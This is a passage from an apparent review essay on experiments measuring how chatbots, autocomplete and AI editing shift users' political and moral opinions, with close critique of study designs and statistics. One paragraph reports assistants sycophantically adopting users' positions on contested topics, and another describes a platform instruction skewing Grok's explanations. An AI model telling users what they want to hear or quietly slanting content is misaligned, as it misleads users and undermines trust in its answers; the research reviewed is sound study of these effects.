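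In one task, participants used the chatbot to learn about two obscure topics. One was a topic conservatives tend to support, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder. The other was one liberals tend to support, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against wildlife trafficking. On the liberal topics, the conservative chatbot made people of both parties less supportive than the neutral one did. The regression coefficients were about 1.4, which means roughly four times the odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction. The liberal chatbot had no detectable effect on these topics compared with the neutral one.

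The reason seems to be that the neutral chatbot had already made both parties more supportive of the liberal topics. Most participants began by asking it what the topic was. Fisher and colleagues suggest that without cues from politicians, people judged a topic by whichever aspect stood out to them, so a Republican might like the Lacey Act because it punishes criminals. A plain description may also make an existing law sound sensible. On the conservative topics, the neutral chatbot made Republicans more supportive and Democrats less.

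The result for the liberal topics resembles normalisation, since people became more accepting of something after an AI described it without recommending it. But it is weak evidence that an AI can normalise a contested practice. The study had no group without an AI, and about two-thirds of the Republicans and three-quarters of the Democrats said they had known nothing about the liberal topic beforehand. These participants were forming an opinion for the first time, whereas nearly everyone already has a view about eating meat.

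In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing spare money between schools, welfare, public safety and veterans. The chatbot commented on their first budget, and they could then revise it. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot took 5.7% of the budget from schools and added 5.5% for veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal one added 5.0% for schools and took 6.6% from public safety.

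The researchers used GPT-4 to classify the chatbots' messages. The three versions used much the same persuasion techniques but stressed different values. The conservative one emphasized safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one emphasized fairness and the most vulnerable residents. This analysis describes how the framing differed, but it doesn't show that framing alone caused the changes, because the biased chatbots also made recommendations. In one published conversation, the chatbot told the participant that public safety and veterans "should take precedence".

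In a later experiment, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of framing. They had 336 Americans rate their preferred level of defence spending from 1 (cut substantially) to 8 (raise substantially), before and after talking to one of three chatbots. All three were supposed to use the same accurate facts. Two appealed to fiscal conservatism, one to argue for lower defence spending and the other for higher.

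The paper concludes that value framing by itself can change people's preferences. But both of these chatbots had instructions to "persuasively convince the user" and to appeal to the same value, so they differed mainly in the conclusion they argued for. The neutral chatbot had instructions to avoid persuading. The experiment therefore tests persuasion that uses a value, much like the open persuasion about trolleys and laptops, rather than the effect of changing the values behind an otherwise neutral discussion.

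| Chatbot | Average change in preferred defence spending |
|---|---|
| Argued for a decrease | −0.44 |
| Neutral | −0.25 |
| Argued for an increase | +0.18 |

Only the chatbot that argued for an increase had a significantly different effect from the neutral chatbot. The chatbot that argued for a decrease lowered people's ratings, but ratings also fell more than half as much with the neutral chatbot.

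The fall in the neutral group was not statistically significant after Wise and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, though the uncorrected p-value was 0.007. It could reflect the trade-offs the chatbot raised, thinking about the question for longer, or noise in the ratings, and nobody can tell which because the study had no group without AI. The published counts make the fall even more doubtful, because 24 people in the neutral group raised their rating and only 17 lowered it. Those 17 would have had to lower their ratings by an average of more than three points to produce the reported fall.

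The researchers also excluded 178 of the 514 people they had recruited, including those who sent too few messages. These exclusions may have partly undone the random assignment.

### Did people dig in?

Wise and colleagues highlight a backfire effect, in which an argument pushes people further from its conclusion. They report that people with strong views tended to harden them when a chatbot argued against their values. Of 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that argued for cuts, 12 ended up preferring higher spending than before. But 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral chatbot did the same, so the apparent backfire amounts to three people.

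The evidence for liberals is weaker. The paper reports that the case for more spending backfired with 32 of the 62 liberals who heard it, but these 32 kept the same rating while arguing with the chatbot, sometimes angrily. Only 7 lowered their rating, about the same proportion as with the neutral chatbot, and 23 raised it. Some liberals had already chosen the lowest rating, so the scale may have hidden some backfire. Still, the ratings mostly show that many liberals resisted the argument, not that they became more opposed to spending.

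The conversations offer a little evidence about how people interpret neutrality. Eight conservative men became confrontational with their chatbot, mostly with the neutral one or the one that favored cuts. The researchers think the neutral one angered them by not agreeing with them. These users apparently took the lack of agreement as opposition, whereas under the tacit-endorsement argument they would have taken the lack of objection as approval.

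The effect on defence spending also didn't extend to five other kinds of spending, including national security, for which ratings didn't differ significantly between the three groups. This contrasts with the claim that talking about dilemmas changed people's views on abortion and gun control, and is another reason to want the total effects from the dilemmas study.

### Help with the wording

A writing assistant can bring in values even less conspicuously, because the user asks it only for help with wording. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those given an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side were twice as likely as people writing without AI to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and significantly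 more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and her colleagues extended this to other questions in a study published in March 2026. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that one of her reasons was that autocomplete suggestions now appear in tools such as Gmail and Google Docs. The issues included standardised testing, voting by felons and the death penalty, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People who saw the biased suggestions shifted towards the AI's positions. They tended not to see the suggestions as biased or notice that their views had changed.

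Warnings did not help. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that attitudes still shifted even though the team had warned people about the bias both before and after the writing task. Fisher's team had similarly found that people who recognised their chatbot's bias shifted about as much as people who didn't. That comparison was weaker because the sample was small and people who spot bias may differ from others in many ways, whereas the Cornell researchers gave the warnings themselves.

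One possible explanation is that people who write an argument in their own name come to believe it, and that knowing where a phrase came from doesn't make it less convincing. If so, the effect would depend on which words the AI suggests, and neither telling users that it has a slant nor its general reputation for neutrality would do much to protect them.

Models also change the slant of existing text. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models to improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the author's meaning. LinkedIn offered users a similar feature for more than two years. The researchers scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the edit. Every model shifted posts towards one side on at least some topics. For example, Gemma 3, a small Google model, made posts more favourable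 to abortion and feminism and less favourable to atheism. The results exclude edits that reversed the author's stance, because the researchers reasoned that few people would post them. Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025) likewise found that 12 models altered the moral content of texts, to varying degrees.

Small edits could add up if many people read one another's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this by assuming that each person's opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, with weight λ, and the edited opinions of the people they follow. Editing keeps a share m of the distance between a post and the position the AI treats as neutral. In the simplest version, where everyone uses the AI, is equally stubborn and has equal influence, the long-run shift in average opinion is (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) times the shift that a single round of editing would cause. With λ =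 0.3 and m = 0.8, that is 0.7/0.44, or about 1.6 times. In simulations on a real network of Twitter users, the shift in opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times as large as the bias from a single round. But the model assumes that readers move towards what they read, which experiments on people have to establish.

A platform can also set the slant, deliberately or by accident. The same researchers recreated the X feature that uses the Grok model to explain posts, and tested it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's statements supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post and 4% opposed it. The researchers traced most of the imbalance to a single line in X's published instructions, which called for insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without that line, the imbalance was no longer statistically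 significant. Users of the feature would have seen only three bullet points of background, and no experiment has yet measured how reading them affects views on abortion.

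## Ordinary conversation with no assigned stance

Most chatbot users talk to a model that nobody has told to argue for anything. Three large experiments have tested whether such conversations change users' attitudes. One detected no effect, one found changes across dozens of policy questions, and one found a shift on feminism. The experiments measured different things, and a small effect that varies by topic would be consistent with all three results.

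### Liberal and conservative models

The policy experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues compared steered and unsteered models directly. The researchers first gave 43 models survey questions for American voters to find the most conservative-leaning and most liberal-leaning models on each topic. On gun control, for example, the conservative-leaning models included Grok 4.3 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and the liberal-leaning ones included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same models were used in the steered and unsteered conditions, so only the instructions differed.

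The table shows how each kind of model changed the odds that a participant chose the conservative side of a proposal. The baseline combines participants who talked to the both-sides chatbot with those who had no conversation.

| Condition | Instruction to the model | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative-leaning, steered | Argue the conservative side | 2.16 (1.74 to 2.67) |
| Conservative-leaning, unsteered | Stay on topic and behave naturally | 0.97 (0.81 to 1.17) |
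| Liberal-leaning, unsteered | Stay on topic and behave naturally | 0.99 (0.82 to 1.19) |
| Liberal-leaning, steered | Argue the liberal side | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.82) |
| Both sides | Present both sides | Baseline |
| No conversation | None | Baseline |

Steered models moved people 10.6 percentage points further towards the side the models argued than unsteered ones did. People who talked to an unsteered conservative-leaning model were no more likely to choose the conservative side than people who talked to an unsteered liberal-leaning one (odds ratio 0.98, 95% interval 0.82 to 1.17). If opinion is evenly split, that interval allows for a gap of at most about five percentage points. The researchers planned for up to 2,000 participants but stopped at about 1,500 because more data would almost certainly not have revealed an effect. Excluding people who never typed anything hardly changed the result.

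According to the paper's abstract, discussing an issue with a model shifted people's views by 3.5 percentage points on average, more than a typical campaign advertisement does. That average includes both steered and unsteered conversations, but the entire shift came from the steered ones.

The experiment is good evidence that an unsteered model doesn't pull people towards the side its survey answers favour. But the models may not have expressed that leaning much in conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues measured each model's leaning by telling it to pretend to be an American voter, and several models refused to take positions when asked to answer as an AI. "Conservative-leaning" was also relative, since every model's survey answers fell on the Democratic side overall. In a sample chat window, the AI opened by offering to explain the proposal, list pros and cons, debate it, or name its supporters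 and opponents. A participant who asked for pros and cons would have received a fairly balanced presentation.

The unsteered models barely moved people relative to the baseline, whether the models leaned conservative or liberal. The baseline comparisons are needed because comparing the two kinds of model with each other would not reveal a shift that both caused in the same direction.

### Changes like those in group discussion

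In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens rates some policies, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the policies in small groups, questions competing experts, and then rates the policies again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether talking to an AI changes opinion in the same directions as deliberation did, using 65 proposals from four American polls of this kind. Some of the proposals are about climate, voting, taxes and benefits, but more than half are about how chatbots should behave, such as whether they should be as human-like as possible.

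The researchers had 4,088 Americans rate the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talk to one of six models (including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4), and rate the proposals again. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the topic, for ten minutes on average, and the control group talked about travel. In the discussion condition, the models' only instruction was not to reveal their name or maker. Participants could edit a suggested opening message, which asked the chatbot to be a discussion partner while they explored their own views. This setup resembles ordinary use more than a debate does, though the message may also have encouraged the models to be even-handed.

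About 44% of the people who discussed a topic said that the conversation had changed their views. That figure is hard to interpret because each person had rated several proposals and could answer yes if their view of any one of them had changed. People are also poor judges of what has influenced them, as the trolley experiments showed.

The ratings themselves moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions. Like the 18.5-point average in the AdviceAI study, these figures ignore direction, so random variation in people's ratings adds to them instead of cancelling out. If that variation follows a bell curve, it alone produces an average change of about 1.13 times the standard deviation of the variation in a single rating. A standard deviation of 0.83 points would therefore produce an average change of 0.94 even if no one's views had changed. Hewitt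 and colleagues report that views changed significantly more in the discussion group than in the control group, so noise can't explain everything. But the discussion's effect is only the change beyond the control group's, not the full 0.94 or 1.30.

Their comparison with the deliberative polls is more informative because it averages the change on each proposal, keeping its direction, so most of the individual noise cancels out. Support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction after the AI conversations as it had in the poll. This association was statistically significant for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01), but for neither in the control group. The researchers conclude that discussing the issue caused the changes. That is probably right, but the control group is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Each proposal had roughly 255 people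 in the discussion group and 85 in the control group, so the control averages were much noisier and an association would have been harder to detect.

The six models had similar effects. Their effects differed significantly on only one of the 12 topics, and that difference was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. An AI and a group of citizens may move opinion in the same directions because they bring up the same well-known considerations.

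The standard deviation of people's ratings fell by 0.13 points in the deliberative polls, meaning opinions drew closer together, but rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations. That rise was statistically significant when the researchers compared ratings before and after, but not when they compared the discussion group with the control group (p = 0.07), so some of it may come from rating the same proposals twice. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the AI conversations. One explanation the researchers suggest is that the models told people what they wanted to hear. If the conversations did push people apart, the average changes understate how many people changed their ratings.

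### A default lean on feminism

The clearest evidence that a model with no assigned stance can shift opinion comes from a study in Britain, *The AI's Poker Face* (2026). Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues asked 616 people to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most of them then had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o, averaging a little over ten minutes, and answered the question again. One version of the model had no assigned stance. The other two had instructions to maintain that feminism has not gone far enough, or that it has gone too far, as long as the position was tenable. Neither of these two had instructions to persuade. The control group recorded a short spoken statement of their own views.

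| Model's assigned stance | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" |
| None | 0.37 towards "not far enough" |
| Feminism has gone too far | 0.38 towards "too far" |

The standard error for the model with no stance was 0.14, so the true shift could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.65 points. Ratings in the control group were very stable, with a correlation of 0.94 between the two answers, which helped the study detect a shift this small. People who started closer to "too far" moved more.

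The results would be lopsided in this way if the model moved everyone 0.29 points towards "not far enough" whatever its instructions, and an assigned stance added a shift of 0.67 points in its own direction. These two numbers are chosen to match the steered results (0.67 + 0.29 = 0.96 and 0.67 − 0.29 = 0.38). With no assigned stance, the shift would then be 0.29, which is close to the observed 0.37.

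Frantzi and colleagues attribute the shift in users' views to the model's own leaning, and the transcripts fit that explanation. When the model argued that feminism has not gone far enough, it introduced new facts or examples in 98% of conversations and usually engaged with the user's reasons. When it argued that feminism has gone too far, it hedged and changed the subject more, and it engaged with the reasons of only about a quarter of the people who disagreed with it. But the researchers acknowledge that there may be fewer widely accepted arguments for that position, and that social pressure may have affected people's answers. The control group's short recording also involved much less thinking about feminism than a ten-minute conversation, so some of the shift could come from reflection.

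Two other studies found small shifts when a model leaned one way but had not been told to persuade. In an experiment by Matthew Shu and colleagues, 1,912 people read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and the American student protests of 1968. Some read Wikipedia's account and others read a default summary by GPT-4o, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* reports that the average opinion score was 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after the AI summary, which is slightly more liberal. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), models led discussions of the American presidential candidates. They gave good and bad points about both, but the information often favoured Joe Biden. Of 66 participants who had leaned towards neither candidate, 16 moved towards Biden and two towards Donald Trump.

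### Why the results seem to disagree

The three main experiments differ in nearly every part of their design.

| | Aldahoul and colleagues | Hewitt and colleagues | Frantzi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Guns, immigration, policing, taxes | 65 proposals, over half about chatbots | Feminism |
| Conversation | Typed, 3 minutes | Typed, about 10 minutes | Spoken, about 10 minutes |
| Outcome | Support or oppose, asked once | 0 to 10, before and after | 0 to 10, before and after |
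| Unsteered result | No detectable shift towards either side | Shifts in the same directions as deliberative polls | 0.37 points towards "not far enough" |

The outcome scale explains much of the difference in findings. If people's ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 10, moving everyone by 0.37 points would carry only three or four people in every hundred across the midpoint, and only those people would change their answer to a support-or-oppose question. The intervals for the unsteered models in the American experiment allow for changes of about five percentage points, so an effect as large as the one on feminism could have gone undetected.

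The two American studies also measured different kinds of opinion change. Aldahoul and colleagues coded every answer as liberal or conservative and combined the proposals. If a conversation made people more supportive of one gun control measure and less supportive of another, the two changes would cancel out. Hewitt and colleagues analyzed each proposal separately, so they could find a pattern unrelated to party.

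Conversation length is a weaker explanation, because steered models had a large effect in three minutes. A slight lean might still take longer to affect users, especially if they spend the first minute asking what the proposal means. No experiment has varied only the length of an unsteered conversation, so this is a guess.

The subject and the model's lean probably matter more. Many Americans have firm views on guns and immigration, but few have thought much about whether a chatbot should cite local newspapers. Ratings moved more on the chatbot questions, although they may also be noisier when the questions are unfamiliar. A model can also list pros and cons on gun control but favour one side on feminism, as GPT-4o appears to have done.

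If this is right, an unsteered conversation moves people a little towards whichever view the model's chosen considerations favour. This gives no general support to the normalisation claim. In the feminism study, the unsteered model made people less satisfied with the status quo. But none of the three experiments measured how wrong people think a practice is, and a model whose default considerations favoured an existing practice might well move people towards accepting it.

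### How neutral default answers are

Aldahoul and colleagues also measured how far models lean politically when they answer real questions. They took 1,019 short political conversations that Americans had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and put the users' questions to five newer models. Three other models classified each answer as liberal, conservative or neutral, and the researchers used the majority label.

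The judges classified 81% of the original GPT answers as neutral, compared with between 64% (Mistral Large 3) and 80% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the newer models' answers. Every model's remaining answers were more often liberal than conservative. On abolishing the death penalty, the original answers were typically neutral, while most of the newer models' answers were liberal. Grok 4.1 Fast often took sides, but its average lean was modest because its liberal answers (20%) were partly offset by its conservative ones (13%, the highest share of any model).

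These percentages are rough. The judges agreed with one another only modestly, and each saw all six answers to a question together, which may have made small differences look larger. Answers labeled neutral can also include different considerations. For example, two answers about the death penalty could both be labeled neutral even if one focuses on wrongful convictions and the other on the families of victims.

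Models seem to take sides more often when they write on a user's behalf. For *IssueBench* (2025), Röttger, Hinck and colleagues gave eight models from late 2024 thousands of requests such as "write a blog about" a neutrally worded issue. GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half of its texts on 180 of the 212 issues. That stance was neutral on 69 issues and positive or negative on 111. Hardly anyone would want neutrality on some of the 111, such as domestic violence, but most of the 212 issues are contested.

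A model's stance can also depend on the user. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, including vegan ethics and animal experimentation, with other models playing the users. The typical assistant's final position followed the user's on 50% of topics when the user kept asking for its opinion, and on 79% when the user argued a side without asking. Two people who discuss eating meat with the same unsteered model may therefore hear it favour opposite conclusions, and averaging over both might show no influence even if it influenced each of them.

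### How often users raise such issues

Politics makes up a small share of what people discuss with chatbots. Aldahoul and colleagues classified 3.5% of 42,300 American conversations as political, using WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT models that users had agreed to share. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) examined 4.3 million conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.3% of WildChat, ranging by region from 2.3% in North America to 5.8% in sub-Saharan Africa. The share was 3.9% on a site where people compare models and 18.7% among conversations that users had chosen to publish. People presumably publish the chats they find interesting, so the last figure is a poor guide to private use.

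Most political messages were practical. About 65% asked for information or an explanation, 13% for help with writing, and 12% for help with a document. Only 9.4% expressed an opinion or argued. Zu counted a question about a government form as political, and the classifier also tended to include borderline cases, so serious discussion of a contested issue is rarer than the totals suggest. In WildChat, political content was more common in long conversations, appearing in 2.6% of those with a single user message and 12.4% of those with eleven or more.

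OpenAI reported about 700 million weekly users and 18 billion weekly messages for ChatGPT in July 2025, as Zu notes, or about 26 messages per user a week. If 3% of those messages were political, the average user would send about 40 political messages a year and express an opinion or argue in about four of them. Heavy users would send many more. This estimate is rough, and the shares it uses come from people who are not typical of all users.

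These counts are a poor measure of how often users encounter the silence that worries critics, when an AI could raise a moral objection and doesn't. The counts omit requests such as one for a pork recipe, which isn't political and contains no moral question, but where silence would be harmful according to the tacit-endorsement argument. They also omit most private moral questions, such as whether to break a promise to a relative. The counts suggest that people seldom debate contested issues with an AI, but encounters with this silence may be far more common.

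### Repeated conversations

A shift of 0.37 points could matter if it accumulated. If each conversation about an issue moves a person by *s* points, and a share *r* of the accumulated shift remains when the next one begins, the total approaches *s*/(1 − *r*) after many conversations. With *s* = 0.37, the total approaches 0.41 points if a tenth of the shift remains each time, 0.74 if half remains, and 3.7 if nine-tenths remains.

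The last figure is hardly believable, because a second conversation would repeat many of the first one's arguments and people would presumably move less each time. For most issues, even half may be too high if the effects fade as fast as those of political advertisements, since the average user might not return to the same issue for months. The effects would have much less time to fade for someone who plans dinner with a chatbot every evening. But no one has shown that a single recipe changes anyone's views, and if each recipe has no effect, many of them would have none either.

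Small effects can also matter even if they don't accumulate. If an unsteered model with a hundred million users moved 3% of them across the midpoint on some issue, that would be three million people. Aldahoul and colleagues could not rule out an effect of this size, and they leave open whether long-term use would renew or compound small shifts.

Experiments that last for weeks could test this directly, but the existing ones on chatbots have focused on other outcomes. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) had people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and examined whether they came to prefer an AI or a human for personal conversations. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people over 20 daily sessions, some on political topics. It varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship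 with the user, and reports how this affected people's preferences about the AI.

Social media offers a partial comparison. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made their political opinions more conservative. Seeing a different selection of material over a sustained period can therefore change people's attitudes even if nobody presents them with an argument. But earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found no political effect. A feed also shows people what other people think, which a chatbot usually doesn't.

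Observational data cover longer periods but can't isolate the cause. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) compares political posts from before and after chatbots became widely available, and concludes that ideological divisions grew while hostility fell. When the researchers moved the assumed start date six months earlier as a check, they still found small but statistically significant changes among both liberal and conservative authors, so other political trends can evidently look like effects of chatbots in this kind of analysis.

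*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a research proposal, describes the kind of experiment that is missing. It would track people's political attitudes over six months of chatbot use, comparing those who use the AI freely with those whose AI is instructed to present balanced perspectives.

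## When the AI presents both sides: effects on users' own attitudes

A model may not give both sides of an issue unless it is instructed to. The most direct test of whether balance changes what people think is to compare people who talk to a model with that instruction to people who have no conversation. The largest such experiment detected no average shift in opinion, though it narrowly failed to rule out one big enough to matter. In a much smaller experiment, nearly a third of people changed their opinion after a balanced chat. The two results are compatible because the first is an average shift and the second is the share of people who changed their opinion.

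### What counts as balanced

An answer can meet the simplest standard of balance, a paragraph for each side, and still be lopsided if it gives one side's best argument and a weak one for the other. Stray and colleagues judge balance by each side's average approval of an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The most neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

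The frontier requirement excludes answers that displease everyone equally. A refusal might annoy both sides equally, so that the gap is zero, but it isn't neutral in this sense if both sides would prefer some other answer.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
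| GPT-5.4, both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Grok's default answers were almost as even as the two-sided ones, but both sides liked them less.

Earlier research gave reason to expect two-sided answers to do worse than this. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television news reports about the 1982 massacre in Beirut. Each group thought the reports were biased against its own side and expected them to turn neutral viewers against it. If people react to chatbots in the same way, an animal advocate will see a balanced answer about pork as a defence of farming, and a pig farmer will see it as an attack. The advocate might well be right that the answer makes other readers more favourable to farming, but feeling that it helps the other side is poor evidence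 that it does.

People don't always see AI answers as hostile to their own side, however. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in how models discussed contentious topics. More users trusted the models when prompts made the answers more neutral. The approval scores above are consistent with this, since each side scored the two-sided answers only about 0.06 lower than an answer that argued its own case.

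Approval fell much more on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer included both sides instead of only theirs. Stray and colleagues attribute such large drops to people disapproving of the other side being included at all. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". Critics who call neutrality tacit endorsement similarly argue that including a defence of a gravely wrong practice concedes too much, however fairly the answer presents the other side.

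### Both sides compared with no conversation

The policy experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues compared people who talked to a balanced chatbot with people who had no conversation. The chatbot was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, instructed to present both sides, and the researchers used that model in no other condition. People who talked to it had 1.03 times the other group's odds of choosing the conservative side of a proposal (90% interval 0.84 to 1.27).

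If half of people would choose the conservative side without a conversation, these figures imply that about 51% would after a balanced one. The data are also compatible with anything from 46% to 56%, so the balanced chatbot may have moved people to the left, to the right, or not at all.

The researchers had predicted that the two conditions would be equivalent, and they describe a balanced conversation as inert because the interval includes 1. That shows only that they didn't detect a difference. Showing equivalence would require the whole interval to fall between 0.80 and 1.25, the margin implied by their smallest effect of interest. The interval's upper end is 1.27, so they narrowly missed showing equivalence.

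They might have shown it if they had not stopped recruiting early, which they did because of the results for the unsteered models. The balanced-chatbot and no-conversation groups together supplied at most about 1,500 of the study's 6,072 answers, so this comparison was less precise than most of the others. If the study had reached its planned maximum of 2,000 people and the estimate had stayed the same, the interval would have shrunk to roughly 0.86 to 1.23, inside the margin.

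The result is still decent evidence against a large effect. At the same 50% baseline, the model instructed to argue the conservative side would have raised that side's share to about 68%. The top of the balanced chatbot's interval is only a third of that shift. The experiment included a group with no AI, a balanced group and groups that heard one side argued, which are all the comparisons needed to tell normalisation from lost correction. Its results look more like lost correction, because the balanced chatbot moved people little or not at all while the one-sided ones moved them a lot.

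But the outcome was a left-right stance on policy, not how acceptable a practice seems, and someone's view of a practice can soften without changing their stance. The left-right coding could also hide a shift towards the status quo, which is sometimes the conservative option and sometimes the liberal one. If a balanced chat made people more comfortable with things as they are, they would become more likely to oppose new restrictions on guns, which counts as conservative, and on immigration, which counts as liberal. Averaged over such proposals, these effects could cancel out and give an odds ratio near 1. Recoding each answer as for or against change would test normalisation more directly and require no new participants.

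### Changing one's mind in either direction

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, counted how many people changed their opinion at all. They recruited 83 people, with an average age of about 26, to discuss whether economic growth helps environmental protection. Each person talked for about five minutes to one of three versions of GPT-3.5. The balanced version answered every argument with one point for it and one against, the opposing version always disagreed, and the reinforcing version always agreed.

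| Chatbot | People | Changed their opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 29 | 9 (31%) |
| Opposing | 27 | 16 (59%) |
| Reinforcing | 27 | 9 (33%) |

Two coders sorted each person's stated opinion into support, opposition or no clear stance. Any move between categories counted as a change, even from support to no clear stance, so these percentages don't show which way people moved.

Counting how many people changed their minds doesn't show whether opinion moved overall towards accepting a practice, which normalisation would require. The opposing chatbot, for example, argued against whatever each participant thought. At the start, 42 of the 83 participants supported the statement and 37 opposed it. If the chatbot persuaded equal numbers on each side, it could change most people's minds without altering the balance of opinion. Similarly, three in ten people could change their opinion after using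 a balanced chatbot while average opinion stayed the same.

It is unclear whether the chatbot caused those changes, because the experiment had no group without a chatbot and some people answer differently when asked the same thing twice. A third of the reinforcing group also changed their opinion, even though their chatbot agreed with everything they said and so can hardly have argued them out of it. Perhaps about a third would have changed anyway, after thinking aloud for five minutes or because the coders read a vague answer differently the second time. If so, the balanced chatbot may have had no effect of its own.

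It is also unclear when participants gave their second opinion. According to the methods section, they gave it after the chat with the AI, but according to the discussion section, they shifted during a later conversation with a member of the research team, who disagreed with every participant and then worked towards a consensus. Any influence from that conversation would have added to the changes in all three groups.

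The groups were small, so these figures are very imprecise. The 95% interval for the balanced group's 31% runs from about 17% to 49%. The true difference between the balanced and reinforcing chatbots could be around 25 percentage points in either direction, so their near-identical results don't show that they had similar effects.

The only statistically significant difference was between the opposing and balanced chatbots. (The paper's summary table also lists one between the opposing and reinforcing chatbots, but the results section reports none, and the published counts agree with the results section.) Even this finding is fragile, because the counts give a p-value of about 0.03 and Song and colleagues made three such comparisons. They allowed for this when they compared the groups' ways of talking, by requiring a p-value below 0.0167, but not when they compared changes of opinion. Under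 that stricter threshold, the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots would not have been significant.

The opposing chatbot may have changed more minds, but participants trusted it less, rating it 4.56 on a seven-point scale, against 5.49 for the balanced version and 5.17 for the reinforcing one. A few called it pushy or complained that it switched sides when they did. A developer who wanted an AI to object to pig farming would have to consider this loss of trust, since users may stop consulting an adviser they don't trust. However, a chatbot that held one consistent view might not lose as much trust as one that contradicted everybody.

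### Why two sides might cancel out

Political scientists studied balanced messages long before chatbots existed. Most early experiments on framing gave people one argument and found that opinion moved towards it. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Sniderman and Theriault pointed out that citizens in a democracy usually hear both sides. They asked people, for instance, whether a group with extreme views should be allowed to hold a rally. The question stressed free speech for some people, the risk of violence for others, and both for the rest. People who heard one argument were more likely to side with it, while those who heard both tended to give answers that fitted the political principles they already held.

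Chong and Druckman, in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), studied what happens when opposing arguments differ in strength. One of their experiments concerned a proposal to limit a city's outward growth. They first had people rate possible arguments to find out which ones seemed strong, such as the preservation of open space or the cost of housing. Strong arguments on opposite sides largely cancelled each other out. When a strong argument was set against a weak one, the strong one had more influence on opinion, and repeating the weak one made little difference.

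A simple model from this research explains why. In the model, a person's attitude is the sum of their considerations, each scored for how far it favours the practice and multiplied by the weight the person gives it. For example, two considerations about pork might be that it is enjoyable and affordable food (+5) and that pigs suffer (−5), with weights that add up to 1.

| Invented person | Weight on food | Weight on suffering | Attitude |
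|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both equal weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The same person, after an answer about food only | 0.7 | 0.3 | +2 |
| The same person, after a balanced answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Seldom thinks about pigs | 0.9 | 0.1 | +4 |
| That person, after a balanced answer | 0.7 | 0.3 | +2 |

A balanced answer about eating pork doesn't change the attitude of a reader who has already taken both sides into account. But it makes a reader who had neglected the case against pork less accepting of eating it, because half of the answer is about that case. The two sides therefore cancel out only if they are about equally strong and the reader is about equally familiar with them.

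Most Americans have heard the usual arguments about guns and taxes many times, so the effects of presenting both sides may well cancel out on these topics. The finding of little or no average effect may not hold for an issue on which most people have heard only one side. In the earlier experiment on obscure laws, where many participants had heard neither side, the neutral chatbot did seem to shift opinion.

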